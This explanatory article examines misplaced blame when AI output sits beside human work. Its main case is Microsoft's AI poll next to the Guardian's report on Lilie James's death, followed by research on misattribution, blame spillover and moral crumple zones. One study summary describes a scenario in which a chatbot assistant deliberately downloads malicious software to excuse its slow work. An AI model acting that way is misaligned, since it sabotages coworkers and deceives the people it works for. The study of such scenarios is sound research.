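# Misplaced blame when AI output and human work share a page

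## What is misplaced blame on a page that mixes AI and human work?

Misplaced blame is blame that lands on someone who did not cause a fault and had neither the duty nor the power to prevent it. The problem is much older than AI, but many news sites, documents and code files now show human work and AI output together, and readers often cannot tell which is which. A composite page is any page, feed, document or code file that mixes the two. The named human is the person or outlet whose name appears on or beside the work. When the AI output is wrong or offensive, that name may be the only one a reader can see.

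### The poll beside the Guardian's report

On 25 October 2023 Lilie James, who was 21, died at the Sydney school where she worked. The Guardian reported her death, and Microsoft republished the article on Microsoft Start, a news site and app also known as MSN. Microsoft Start is an aggregator, a service that republishes or links to work from many publishers on its own pages. The Guardian and other news organisations had licensed their articles to Microsoft for a share of the advertising revenue, as O'Sullivan and Gordon reported in *How Microsoft is making a mess of the news* for CNN.

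Microsoft displayed a poll next to the report with the question "What do you think is the reason behind the woman's death?" Readers could vote for murder, accident or suicide. (The New South Wales State Coroner, Teresa O'Sullivan, found in *Inquest into the deaths of Lilie James and Paul Thijssen* (2025) that James died by homicide.) The poll was in a box to the right of the report and took its subject from the report's text, according to The Conversation's *Do you trust AI to write the news?*. It had an AI label, which is a visible notice that AI made or changed some content. The label's words, "Insights from AI", are visible in a screenshot that the Guardian supplied for The Verge's *Microsoft AI inserted a distasteful poll into a news report* (2023).

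Some readers blamed the reporter anyway. One wrote that "the author should be ashamed", according to The New York Times' *Microsoft Criticized for Embedding ‘Crass’ A.I. Poll Beside News Article* (2023). Another gave the reporter's first name and wrote that the reporter "should be sacked for that poll", according to Neowin's *The Guardian battles controversy over offensive AI-backed poll, blames Microsoft for it*. "The author" in the first comment could mean whoever wrote the poll, but the second comment names the reporter, so at least one reader certainly made the mistake. Press coverage quoted only a handful of comments and didn't count how many readers blamed the Guardian, blamed Microsoft or were simply angry, so it is unknown how common the mistake was among people who saw the page.

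Windows Central's *It's another AI failure for Microsoft News* reports that some readers believed the author had made the poll and the outlet was blaming AI to cover its tracks. If this is right, it matters a good deal, because those readers noticed the claim that AI was involved and disbelieved it, which is a different problem from not noticing it. But the article quotes no such comment, and the other coverage doesn't mention this belief, so the report deserves some caution.

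The poll stayed up for four days. Microsoft removed it on Monday 30 October, after the Guardian got in touch. Neowin reported that critical comments were still on the page on Tuesday morning, so visitors could read them without seeing the poll that had prompted them.

On that Tuesday Anna Bateson, chief executive of Guardian Media Group, wrote to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. She called the poll potentially distressing for James's family and damaging to the reputations of the newspaper and the individual journalists. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback*, she wanted Microsoft to add a note to the poll taking "full responsibility for it". She also wanted an assurance that Microsoft would not use experimental technologies "on or alongside" Guardian journalism without explicit approval, and that it would always tell users clearly where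 generative AI had produced extra units and features. She added that the Guardian had already asked Microsoft to keep such technologies off its journalism.

Microsoft told the press that it had switched off its own polls on all news articles and was investigating the cause. It accepted that "a poll should not have appeared alongside an article of this nature". Switching off the polls for every publisher was more than the Guardian had asked for, but the statement fell short by not mentioning the reporter, whom readers had blamed, or making clear that the Guardian had no part in the poll. The Guardian's director of public policy told The New York Times that by that Thursday Microsoft had still not added a note taking responsibility.

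### Four questions

"Who was responsible for the poll?" looks like one question, but it runs together four that can have different answers:

1. Who made the part at fault?
2. Who caused it to appear?
3. Who could have prevented it?
4. Whom do readers blame?

An AI system run by Microsoft made the poll, according to the poll's label and the Guardian's account. The Verge asked Microsoft whether AI had generated the poll and how moderators had missed it. Microsoft's reply answered neither question, though it referred to "Microsoft-generated polls". Knowing that a program produced the wording does little to settle who is to blame, because people at Microsoft chose to run such a program on news pages and to publish its output.

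That choice caused the poll to appear. According to The Conversation, the likely reason was commercial. Polls and quizzes hold readers' attention, which makes them more likely to respond to advertisements, and AI makes such extras cheap to produce. The Conversation points out that a poll on the result of a coming match would have done no harm. The trouble came from attaching a routine feature to a story about a young woman's death. In its statement, Microsoft also identified the error as the pairing of the poll with the article.

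Microsoft, unlike the reporter, could also have prevented the poll by having a person read the page before publication or by keeping polls off stories about deaths. According to O'Sullivan and Gordon, more than 800 editors worked on the site in 2018, before Microsoft laid editors off and told some of them that automation would replace them. Ryn Pfeuffer, a former contractor, described being told on a call in May 2020 that Microsoft was laying off the entire team. Microsoft would not say how many human editors remained in 2023. It is not public whether anyone looked at the poll before it went up, although The Conversation presumes little or no human review.

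The last question is about what readers think, so only evidence about readers can answer it. A reader who holds the reporter responsible has usually made a mistake in authorship attribution, which is a reader's belief about who made a given part of a page. But readers can also misplace blame when their attribution is correct. They might know that Microsoft made the poll and still think less of the Guardian for appearing beside it. This is blame spillover, the spread of blame from the one at fault to others linked with them.

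Blame is misplaced when the person readers blame neither caused the output to appear nor had the duty or the power to prevent it. Power here means practical control over whether the output appears. The ability to complain is not enough, since the Guardian had complained in advance and Microsoft showed the poll anyway. The definition includes duty separately because people can be at fault for what they failed to check. If an editor whose job is to approve every item on a page goes home early, it is reasonable to blame the editor for a bad AI poll, even though the editor neither made it nor saw it.

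The definition also separates uninvolved humans from involved ones, two groups that public arguments about AI tend to merge. An uninvolved human is a named human who did not make, order or approve the AI output at fault, such as the Guardian's reporter. A columnist who asks a chatbot for a paragraph and publishes it with a false claim is involved, even if they wrote none of it, because they caused the paragraph to appear and could have checked it.

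Some people fall between these positions. Suppose a company orders a junior editor to approve hundreds of AI-written summaries a day, with seconds for each. The editor approves a bad one and takes all the criticism. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The editor did approve the summary, so some blame may be fair, but it seems unfair for the editor to take all of it while the people who designed the job take none.

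### The reporter and the publisher

Blaming the reporter was clearly misplaced, because reporters do not negotiate licences with aggregators and this one had no say over what Microsoft put beside the article. The Guardian's responsibility as a company is harder to judge. The company did not make, order or approve the poll, but it had chosen to license its journalism to Microsoft, it earned money from the arrangement, and it had foreseen the danger. In the letter, Bateson called the poll "exactly the sort of instance that we have warned about". A critic could argue that a publisher which foresees a harm, gets no satisfactory answer and goes on supplying articles has accepted some of the risk on its journalists' behalf.

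Much depends on whether a publisher's option to leave counts as a power to prevent what an aggregator adds. In one sense it obviously does, since without a licence Microsoft would have had no republished Guardian report to put a poll beside. But the publisher can only withdraw everything and lose the revenue, or stay and accept whatever the aggregator adds. Peter Wright of DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, complained to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *The future of news* (2024) that all of the company's dealings with technology platforms were to some degree "take-it-or-leave-it".

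Wright's evidence gives the Guardian's side only limited support. Wright spoke for a publisher with an interest in the complaint, and in that answer named Google, Apple, Meta, TikTok and YouTube but not Microsoft. Jon Slade of the Financial Times told the same session that publishers very rarely have a contract with the services that stand between them and their readers. The Guardian did have a contract with Microsoft, which gave it at least something to bargain over. Bateson, who also gave evidence that day, said that in leaving print publishers had lost a finite collection of stories that editors had deliberately placed "in a particular order and proximity to one another". On Microsoft Start, the Guardian controlled its own article but not what Microsoft placed near it.

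Blame for the poll is misplaced, whether it falls on the reporter or on the Guardian. A critic could separately blame the newspaper, but not the reporter, for staying in the arrangement after asking Microsoft to keep its AI away. The strength of that charge depends on facts the two companies have not made public, such as how long before October 2023 the Guardian made its request and what the licence allowed Microsoft to add. In the comments that the press quoted, readers were angry about the poll and did not raise this second charge.

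### Five ways AI output meets human work

A poll in a box is among the simpler arrangements, because the AI output and the human work at least have a visible border between them. Other composite pages join the two more closely:

- AI output placed beside human work: the poll next to the Guardian's report.
- AI output put in place of part of the work: an AI-written headline over a journalist's article, as some readers of Google Discover, a news feed on phones, have seen.
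- AI output inserted into the work under the human's name: a website adds an AI-written paragraph to a critic's review and leaves the critic's byline as it was.
- AI output blended with human work in co-writing: a novelist and a chatbot revise each other's sentences until neither could say who wrote which.
- AI wrongly credited for human work: a code file's history lists the assistant Copilot as co-author of a change that a programmer wrote alone.

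The arrangement affects how easily readers can tell who produced what. A careful reader can see that a poll is separate from an article, but is unlikely to notice an inserted paragraph, because the byline covers the whole text and the reader has no reason to doubt it. If the website made the change without the critic's approval, the critic in that example is as uninvolved as the Guardian's reporter.

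Co-writing is different because the named human has chosen to use AI. Readers may still be wrong about who wrote a sentence, but the writer normally had the chance to read the text before publishing it, so most of the blame is fair. False credit involves the opposite error. The programmer wrote everything but appears to have had help, so colleagues may wrongly accuse the programmer of passing off a machine's work, or may excuse a human mistake as the machine's.

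Microsoft has since addressed the publishers' side of some of these arrangements. Its undated *MSN AI content policy* requires publishers to guarantee by contract that a human has reviewed any AI-generated material they submit. If AI revises a person's story, a human must review the edits. For AI-assisted work, including AI-modified headlines, Microsoft strongly recommends a disclosure, which is a statement by a person or outlet about their own use of AI. It also recommends a byline for the accountable human, such as "Jane Doe (AI-assisted)". Publishers that submit unreviewed AI-generated material risk suspension.

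The policy contains no procedure for AI items that Microsoft itself adds next to a publisher's article, which was the arrangement at fault in 2023. Its main remedies also assume that the named human used AI. The Guardian's reporter had no AI use to disclose, and an accountable byline on the article would only have repeated the name that angry readers already had. Those readers needed to know that Microsoft had made the poll and that the Guardian had not approved it. A visible label can give readers that information. A provenance record, which is stored data on who or what made and changed a piece of content, can also include it, but a record for the article alone would not have explained the poll.

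## Why would a reader blame someone who had no part in it?

A reader may blame an uninvolved person through misattribution or blame spillover. In misattribution, the reader wrongly believes that the reporter or the newspaper made the faulty item. Whoever wanted the Guardian's reporter sacked apparently made this mistake. In spillover, the reader knows that an AI system made the item but still holds the named person responsible or thinks less of them by association.

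Misattribution and spillover need different remedies. A statement of who made the item should correct misattribution if readers notice and believe it, but it does little about spillover, where readers already knew who made the item and blamed the reporter anyway. The evidence for misattribution is stronger, although most of it comes from studies of other topics, such as trust or memory.

### How readers get the author wrong

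Few readers investigate who made each part of a page. They rely on cues, the most immediate of which is layout. People tend to see things as belonging together when they are close to each other or inside a shared border. Psychologists of perception call these principles proximity and common region. Designers use them when they put a caption directly under its photograph. A poll a few millimetres from an article, on the same background, therefore looks like part of the article, especially if the poll takes its subject from the article's text, as on Microsoft Start.

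Layout can't be the whole explanation. The poll beside the Guardian's report had its own box, and at least one reader still blamed the reporter. Seeing two things as a group is different from believing that one person made both. Newspaper readers see advertisements next to articles every day and don't suppose that the reporter wrote them, because they have learned what an advertisement looks like. Few readers in 2023 had probably learned to recognize AI polls in the same way, and newspapers do run their own polls beside stories, so it was reasonable to guess that the Guardian had made this one.

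Online news also has more than one source. A reporter writes a story, an outlet publishes it, an aggregator republishes it and a friend may pass it on. Communication researchers call the one that delivers the story to the reader the proximate source, and those further back distal sources. Kang, Bae and colleagues (2011), in *Source cues in online news*, tested which sources readers rely on. In an experiment with 231 people, they varied how involved readers were and how credible each source was. Highly involved readers took both sources into account, while readers with little involvement relied mainly on the proximate source.

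On Microsoft Start, Microsoft was the proximate source and the Guardian a distal one. If casual readers had judged the poll by its proximate source, they would have correctly blamed Microsoft. So if the finding extends to blame, it predicts less misplaced blame on an aggregator's pages. But Kang and colleagues measured how readers evaluated a news story, and readers might judge a story's credibility by one source and blame another for its faults. "Nearest" is also ambiguous. The aggregator is the last to handle the story before it reaches the reader, but the closest name to a faulty item on the screen may be the reporter's byline, with the aggregator's logo farther away at the top of the window.

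Readers also forget sources. The Reuters Institute's *I Saw the News on Facebook* tracked the browsing of UK desktop users in March and April 2017 and surveyed them 10 to 48 hours after they had read a particular story. Of the readers who came directly from another page of the outlet's website, 81% could name the outlet, compared with 47% of those who came from social media and 37% of those who came from a search engine. Among those who came from social media or search, more remembered how they had reached the story (67% and 57%, respectively).

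Most readers who couldn't name the outlet chose "I can't remember", so forgetting only sometimes led them to name the wrong one. The next most common answer was the BBC, which 12% of readers coming from social media wrongly named. This suggests that some people who forget the source guess a familiar name, so a large outlet could be blamed for a scandal it had no part in.

Regular readers remembered the outlet much better. When the story came from a person's main source of news, 80% of those arriving from social media and 72% of those arriving from search named the outlet correctly. This is awkward for an outlet with a faulty AI item beside its work, because its regular readers are the most likely to remember whose article it was but may not remember equally well who made the AI item.

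These figures cover only stories that people clicked through to read on the outlet's own site, not stories read inside a platform, as the Guardian's report was on Microsoft Start. Forgetting also doesn't explain comments that readers post while the page is still in front of them, though it matters more for reputation. A reader who knew on the day that Microsoft had made the poll might remember a week later only that there had been something nasty on a Guardian story.

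When AI output isn't visibly separated from human writing, as with a paragraph inserted into a critic's review, readers have only the words to go by. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that people generally identify AI-generated text at close to chance, and that people who don't use AI regularly do particularly badly. In a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, chance would mean getting half of them right.

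Quality doesn't help readers tell human and AI writing apart either. In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024), Swiss participants gave similar quality ratings to human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated news articles before learning which was which. Velasquez and Teston (2026), in *It's giving AI*, asked 76 people to decide who or what had written a set of anonymous texts, and found that they relied on a "felt sense", an intuition about the prose. Such an intuition can lead a reader to credit the critic with a machine's paragraph, or to suspect that a machine wrote a paragraph that was the critic's own work.

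### What readers make of a byline

A byline should help, since it is meant to tell readers who wrote the text. Steve Bien-Aimé and Alyssa Appelman of the University of Kansas, with Mu Wu and Haiyan Jia, tested how readers understand bylines that mention AI. According to the University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved*, every participant read the same story about the safety of the artificial sweetener aspartame, under one of five randomly assigned bylines. One credited only a staff writer, one credited only AI, and the other three credited both a staff writer and an AI "tool", AI "assistance" or AI "collaboration".

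*Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of 269 participants, recruited online to resemble the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 54 people read the story under each byline. They then explained in their own words what they thought the byline meant.

Some readers thought the AI had written most of the article and a human editor had tidied it up. Others thought a person had written nearly all of it and used AI to check facts or improve the wording. One imagined a journalist typing in a few keywords and the AI assembling the article from the internet. Many readers who saw a byline crediting only AI still assumed a human had been involved.

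The plain "staff writer" byline also confused readers, who took it to mean that AI had written at least part of the story. Some suspected that the name had been left out to hide this. Some participants complained that the writing was poor and blamed AI, with no other evidence, even when their byline credited a human. This misattribution runs in the opposite direction from the Guardian case.

Participants also estimated what percentage of the work AI had done, and those who gave higher estimates found the article less credible. Believing that AI was involved may have lowered their trust, since the bylines that mentioned AI did lower readers' opinion of the source and the author. But some readers may have disliked the article for another reason and then guessed that more of it came from AI, much as the participants who complained about the writing did.

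Dolan also reports that people with higher media literacy, meaning a better understanding of how news is produced, were more likely to think that AI had done most of the writing. Participants' general attitude to AI made no significant difference. Knowing more about the media gave people no way to check their guesses in this experiment.

The experiment provides limited evidence about blame. The story contained no planted fault, so participants had nothing to blame anyone for. None of the bylines gave a person's name, and a real name might have prevented much of the suspicion of "staff writer". The bylines also described a whole article, while a label on a poll concerns only one item on the page. Still, the results make it hard to believe that readers will know who did what from a few words such as "with AI assistance". Appelman's explanation is that "people will fill in the gaps" when journalists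 are unclear about what AI did.

### Writers forget too

Zindulka and colleagues tested whether writers know which parts of their work came from AI. They asked 184 adults in the US and the UK to produce 40 short ideas each in response to eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then write a sentence about each idea. Participants had to take half of the ideas and half of the sentences from a chatbot, GPT-4.1 mini, which was locked for the rest. In some cases, therefore, the idea came from the chatbot and the sentence from the participant, and in others it was the reverse.

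About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they had to say whether they had thought of the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than a tenth had guessed this test was coming. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the researchers' statistical model estimated for each combination.

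| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the chatbot supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, participants correctly identified the idea's source only 37.7% of the time, which is worse than chance. They mostly remembered the chatbot's idea as their own. Zindulka and colleagues express this as a 95% drop in the odds of a correct answer, which is accurate but easy to misread. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 92.4% correct the odds are about 12 to 1, and at 37.7% they are about 0.6 to 1, a twentieth as high.

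The usual explanation comes from source monitoring theory. It holds that memories aren't stored with a reliable record of their source, so people work it out later from whatever details they retain, such as what the screen looked like or how hard they had to think. Someone who remembers labouring over a sentence could easily take that effort as a sign that the idea was theirs too. Using the chatbot for both steps leaves more consistent clues, which may be why participants did better in that case than when they used it for only one.

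Participants didn't realise how often they were wrong. For the ideas whose source they identified correctly only 37.7% of the time, their average confidence was 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, hardly lower than the 85 they gave when they had done everything themselves. The researchers estimate that when participants had forgotten the source altogether, they guessed "with AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% for sentences, so they tended to claim ideas as their own but not wording.

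The task may exaggerate the problem, because forty small ideas from one sitting are easier to mix up than the parts of an article that someone has spent a week on and cares about. The participants were also writers, and it can be fair to blame writers who use AI, since they are involved in the work. The experiment bears on misplaced blame mainly because other people depend on what writers say about their own work. An honest co-author may tell an editor that a false claim came from the chatbot when it came from a colleague, or the reverse. Zindulka and colleagues add that people may come across an AI's mistake, misremember it as their own and think less of their own expertise. Readers have no memory of how the text was made, so without a label or other record they have even less to go on than the writers did.

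### Blaming someone known not to have made it

All the mistakes so far are about who made something. Other readers know who made it and blame the named human anyway. Some do so on principle. They may think a newspaper is responsible for whatever appears under its name, much as a restaurant is responsible for a bad oyster from a supplier.

Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, reports a BBC survey of 2,000 people in the UK. In the survey, 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news, and 23% thought that a news organisation should answer for material linked to its name even if an AI introduced the mistake while summarising. 36% said that AI providers should ensure the accuracy of AI responses, and 31% wanted the government or regulators to set and enforce rules.

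The 23% figure for summarisation is more useful, because that statement comes closer to describing an uninvolved publisher. "AI-generated news" could include articles that a newspaper produced with its own AI, and it is sensible to hold the newspaper responsible for those. But respondents were giving a general opinion about who ought to be responsible, and they might not apply it when they see a bad summary on their phone. The questions were also about news organisations, so the answers don't show how many people would blame an individual reporter.

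The restaurant comparison is also flawed, because a restaurant chooses its suppliers and can inspect the oysters, while a publisher has no such control when an AI company summarises its article without asking. Blaming the publisher for the summary is therefore misplaced, even if a quarter of the public finds the principle attractive.

People can blame someone by association without relying on any principle. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) cites research by Uhlmann and colleagues in which people held a criminal's biological relatives morally responsible for the crime. However, kinship is a much stronger bond than appearing on the same web page.

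Research on traits that pass to bystanders is closer to the reporter's situation. If Anna mentions that Ben kicks dogs, listeners tend to think of Ben as cruel, but also of Anna as slightly cruel, although she only described what he did. Psychologists call this spontaneous trait transference. Listeners associate the trait with Anna in memory without believing that she did anything wrong. The experiments in *Interfering with inferential, but not associative, processes underlying spontaneous trait inference* (2007) rule out misattribution as the explanation, because the transfer did not come from mistaking people who described someone else for people who described themselves.

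In *Two faces are better than one*, Goren and Todorov showed participants faces together with descriptions of behaviour. Even when clearly told that a face had nothing to do with the behaviour, participants still linked the implied trait to that face, though less strongly than to the face of someone who had actually behaved that way. This effect disappeared when the researchers visually separated the face from the description, or when participants saw a relevant and an irrelevant face together. If the same holds for web pages, a disclaimer alone might not fully protect a reporter, and moving the faulty item away from the article or prominently showing who was responsible for it might help.

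But these findings may not fully carry over to news pages. Readers there usually see a reporter's name, and when researchers replaced the photographs in such experiments with names, participants still attached traits to the people who had behaved badly but no longer to the people who had merely described them. This suggests that a columnist whose photograph appears beside a faulty AI item is at more risk than a reporter with a printed byline. The experiments also concerned people's behaviour, and readers may not infer a trait from a tasteless poll in the same way.

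### From one AI to other AIs

Researchers studying spillover from AI have mostly asked whether one system's failure damages the reputation of other systems. According to Manoli and colleagues, Longoni and colleagues ran 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, on wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. People generalised from one AI's mistake to other AIs more than from one human official's mistake to other humans. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference.

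Manoli and colleagues extended the question to morality. In their first experiment, 720 people in the US read about a workplace assistant described as either a person or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its coworkers' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing unusual happened. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and other assistants of its type were to act immorally.

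The misconduct raised the average rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, and that of human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases were not significantly different, so at this point one assistant's misconduct appeared to harm its group's reputation about equally for AIs and humans.

In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people rated AIs in general and humans in general. After an AI called Ezal misbehaved, the rating of all AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61. After a human called Ezal misbehaved, the rating of all humans barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues speculate that people see AIs as much alike and humans as varied, so one AI's misconduct seems informative about the rest, but they did not test this explanation. The two experiments differed in several ways, so it is hard to know which difference mattered.

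In both experiments, blame spread within a category, from one AI to other AIs or from one human assistant to others. A reporter and a poll generator belong to different categories, so these results don't prove that an AI's mistake leads readers to blame the journalist beside it. If blame spreads through similarity, as Manoli and colleagues suspect, little should spread from the poll to the reporter. But a fair amount could if closeness on the page is enough, as the research on faces suggests.

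Neither Manoli and colleagues nor the trait researchers tested spillover from an AI to an uninvolved human beside it, and a published direct test is hard to find. Manoli and colleagues' second experiment did ask participants about both AIs and humans, but it asked about "humans in general" rather than a named reporter. Marketing researchers have found that traits pass from a product or company to people who associate themselves with it, which suggests that a person can pick up traits from something that isn't a person. But those people chose the association, unlike the Guardian's reporter. Spillover from an AI to a person whose work appears beside it is plausible, and the BBC survey gives it some indirect support, but nobody can yet say with confidence how large it is.

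### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps to show how misattribution and spillover combine. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 10,000 people see a publisher's article on an aggregator, with a faulty AI poll beside it. The poll has an AI label, but 70% of the readers miss it. Of those 7,000 readers, 80% assume that the publisher made the poll. The number who misattribute it is therefore

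10,000 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 5,600.

If a more prominent label reduces the share of readers who miss it to 40%, misattributions fall to 3,200. At 20%, they fall to 1,600. The aggregator could also leave the label alone and try to lower the 80%. If it moved the poll well away from the article, perhaps only 40% of those who missed the label would credit the publisher, which would leave 2,800 misattributions.

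Some readers who misattribute the poll won't blame anyone, because they don't mind it. Suppose that half of those who misattribute it blame the publisher. Suppose also that 10% of the readers who don't think the publisher made the poll still blame the publisher through spillover.

| Readers who miss the label | Misattribute the poll | Blame through misattribution | Blame through spillover | Total who blame the publisher |
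|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5,600 | 2,800 | 440 | 3,240 |
| 40% | 3,200 | 1,600 | 680 | 2,280 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 840 | 1,640 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Cutting the share of readers who miss the label from 70% to 20% removes 71% of the misattributions but only about half of the blame. Spillover grows from 440 readers to 840, because more readers know that the publisher didn't make the poll and 10% of them blame it anyway. If every reader noticed the label, 1,000 would still blame the publisher. To reduce that number, the aggregator would have to lower the 10%, perhaps by stating that the publisher had no say in the poll.

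The example assumes that everyone who sees the label believes it, but some of the Guardian's readers reportedly thought that the newspaper was hiding behind AI. It also assumes that the 80% stays the same as the label improves, but people who overlook even a prominent label are probably paying the least attention to the page and may form no opinion about who made the poll. The example also leaves out any effect the label might have on how people see the unlabelled article next to it.

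### An experiment that would measure it

Real values for the 80%, the 50% and the 10% could come from a fairly ordinary experiment. Researchers would show every participant the same article, by a named reporter at a named outlet, on the page of a named platform. Beside it would be the same faulty AI item, for example a flippant poll on a serious story. The method of keeping the content fixed and varying its apparent source has a long history. In *Conceptualizing sources in online news*, 48 people read six identical stories, and the researchers varied only which of four sources had supposedly selected them. Here the researchers would vary three features of the page:

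- **Position:** the poll is right beside the article's text, or well below the end of it.
- **Border:** the poll shares a frame and background with the article, or has its own.
- **Label:** there is no label, or there is a short one such as "Insights from AI", or there is a full statement that the platform made the poll with AI and the outlet neither made nor approved it.

These combine into 12 versions of the page, and each participant would see one. Participants would then rate separately how much they blamed the reporter, the outlet and the platform, and answer an open question about who made the poll. The blame ratings should come first, at least for half of the participants, because asking who made the poll prompts people to think about authorship when they might not have otherwise.

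Two more groups are essential. One would see the article without the poll, so the researchers can measure how much some readers dislike a reporter just for covering an upsetting story. The researchers would tell the other group plainly that the platform made the poll and the outlet had no say, then show them the poll. If this group understood and believed the explanation, any blame they put on the reporter beyond what the no-poll group did must be spillover.

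Within the 12 versions, comparing participants who correctly named the maker with those who didn't could mislead. People who notice who the maker is probably differ from other readers in many ways, including how readily they blame anyone. Telling a whole group the truth avoids this problem because chance decides which group a participant joins.

The experiment would have to be large. Manoli and colleagues calculated that they needed 787 participants to detect a small effect with four groups. About the same number would be enough here to detect an equally small overall effect of position or border. But comparing any two of the 12 pages would take about 390 people per page, or about 4,700 for all 12, plus nearly 800 for the two further groups.

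They would also have to break with the common practice of leaving out participants who fail checks on what they read. Manoli and colleagues did this, and their checks included whether the assistant was an AI or a human. These exclusions make sense in a study of reactions to an AI. In an experiment on misplaced blame, however, researchers mainly need to count the people who are wrong about who made the poll, so leaving them out would remove most of the effect.

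Varying the poll's position would be especially informative in a larger version of the study if it were done for participants who know who made the poll, because moving it down the page can't change what they know. If they still blame the reporter more when the poll is closer, closeness itself increases blame, as the research on faces suggests. If distance makes no difference to them but spillover remains, the more likely explanation is that they believe publishers are responsible for everything near their work.

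The researchers could ask everyone again a week later, to see whether people who had named the platform correctly now attributed the poll to the newspaper. They would also have to decide whether to use a real newspaper. An invented one keeps existing loyalties and grudges out of the results, but it has no regular readers, and the Reuters Institute's figures suggest that regular readers are the most likely to remember whose article it was.

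## When a person and an AI both took part, who gets the blame?

Most experiments on blame and AI concern people who took part in what went wrong, such as a bank employee who worked with the AI, a user who gave it an instruction or a blogger who published its text. In some experiments, the presence of an AI reduces the blame on the people around it, while in others a person gets more blame for having worked with one. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the experiments compared and what participants knew about who did what.

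### How people judge blame

In Malle and colleagues' path model of blame, people first ask whether a person caused the harm. If not, they assign no blame. If so, they ask whether the harm was intentional. For intentional harm, they consider the person's reasons, since someone who breaks a window to rescue a child deserves less blame than a vandal. For unintentional harm, they ask whether the person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. The editor who goes home early instead of checking a poll has both the duty and the ability, so the model predicts a lot of blame.

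*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 199 Americans who acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. The jurors answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, duty and ability, and divided the fault between the parties. The model was fairly good at predicting who got more blame but poor at predicting how much. Where it ranked one party above another, the higher-ranked party got at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if each juror's shares were shuffled at random. But when a juror gave identical answers about two parties, the parties' shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance.

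Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) draws on another theory, the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model. In this model, people blame someone according to how much control that person had over the harm. They consider whether the person acted freely and on purpose, how directly the action caused the harm, and whether the person wanted or foresaw the result. Someone who orders an AI to break into bank accounts acts freely and wants the result, even though the AI causes the theft more directly. Alicke also argues that people who react badly to an event tend to exaggerate how much control someone had over it, as readers who are already angry about a page might.

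When an AI misbehaves, observers often ask what its user could have done about it. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants judged several scenarios and found fault with both the AI and its user in every one. They thought users should understand a system's limits, give it clear instructions and stop when it goes wrong. One said, "I would have actually gone to another model." These complaints concern duty and the ability to prevent harm, as the path model would predict. Other participants blamed the programmers.

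### The moral crumple zone and its reversal

A car's crumple zone folds in a crash to protect the passengers. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a system fails, which protects the technology. *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020) summarises two of her examples. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators took almost all the blame, despite known problems with filters in the water system and a control panel that showed the plant's condition poorly. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, investigators and the public blamed human error, although the plane's speed sensors had failed and imprecise warnings had made it harder for the crew to recover.

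These case studies of famous disasters make a good argument that the people nearest the controls took too much of the blame, but they can't show how much blame the same people would have received without the automation. An experiment can measure that by running the same event with and without the machine.

Hohenstein and Jung studied this in online chat. They recruited 113 students at an American university to message a stranger from their own phones. Some used WhatsApp, and the others used Google Allo, a now-discontinued messaging app that offered "smart replies", short AI-written answers that the user could send with one tap. After five minutes of small talk, each pair had ten minutes to agree which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The stranger worked for the researchers and followed a script, agreeing with some participants and obstructing others until the time ran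 out.

Participants then divided 100% of the responsibility for the outcome. On WhatsApp they divided it between themselves and their partner, while on Allo they could also give some to the AI. When the conversation failed, they assigned their partner 83.5% on WhatsApp and 64.0% on Allo. Their own share hardly differed (16.5% and 20.1%), so most of the difference went to the AI. Hohenstein and Jung had expected the opposite, that smart replies would increase the blame on an obstructive partner.

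Hohenstein and Jung report the AI's share as 7.5%, an average that excludes the highest and lowest fifths of the answers. The three shares had to add up to 100%, so the ordinary average must have been about 16%. Evidently, a minority of participants blamed the AI heavily and many others gave it little or no blame. When the conversation succeeded, the AI's share was close to zero.

This result is odd because the AI had written none of the partner's messages. The researchers' script never used a smart reply that Allo offered. But the script's phrases, such as "Nope. Why?" and "That sucks", came from a set of smart replies that people had rated in earlier research, so participants may reasonably have suspected that their partner was tapping on suggestions. If so, they mistook a person's behaviour for the AI's and blamed the AI for it.

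The experiment is small. Hohenstein and Jung excluded conversations in which the partner's language was unusual, which left 98, and the main comparison was between two groups of 24. The two apps also belonged to different companies. Only the Allo group could blame an AI, and having a third option could by itself lower the partner's share of the blame. Participants whose conversations succeeded had the same option and barely used it, which suggests that the option alone doesn't explain the result, though people may be less willing to credit a machine for success than to blame it for failure.

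### A loan officer with an AI teammate

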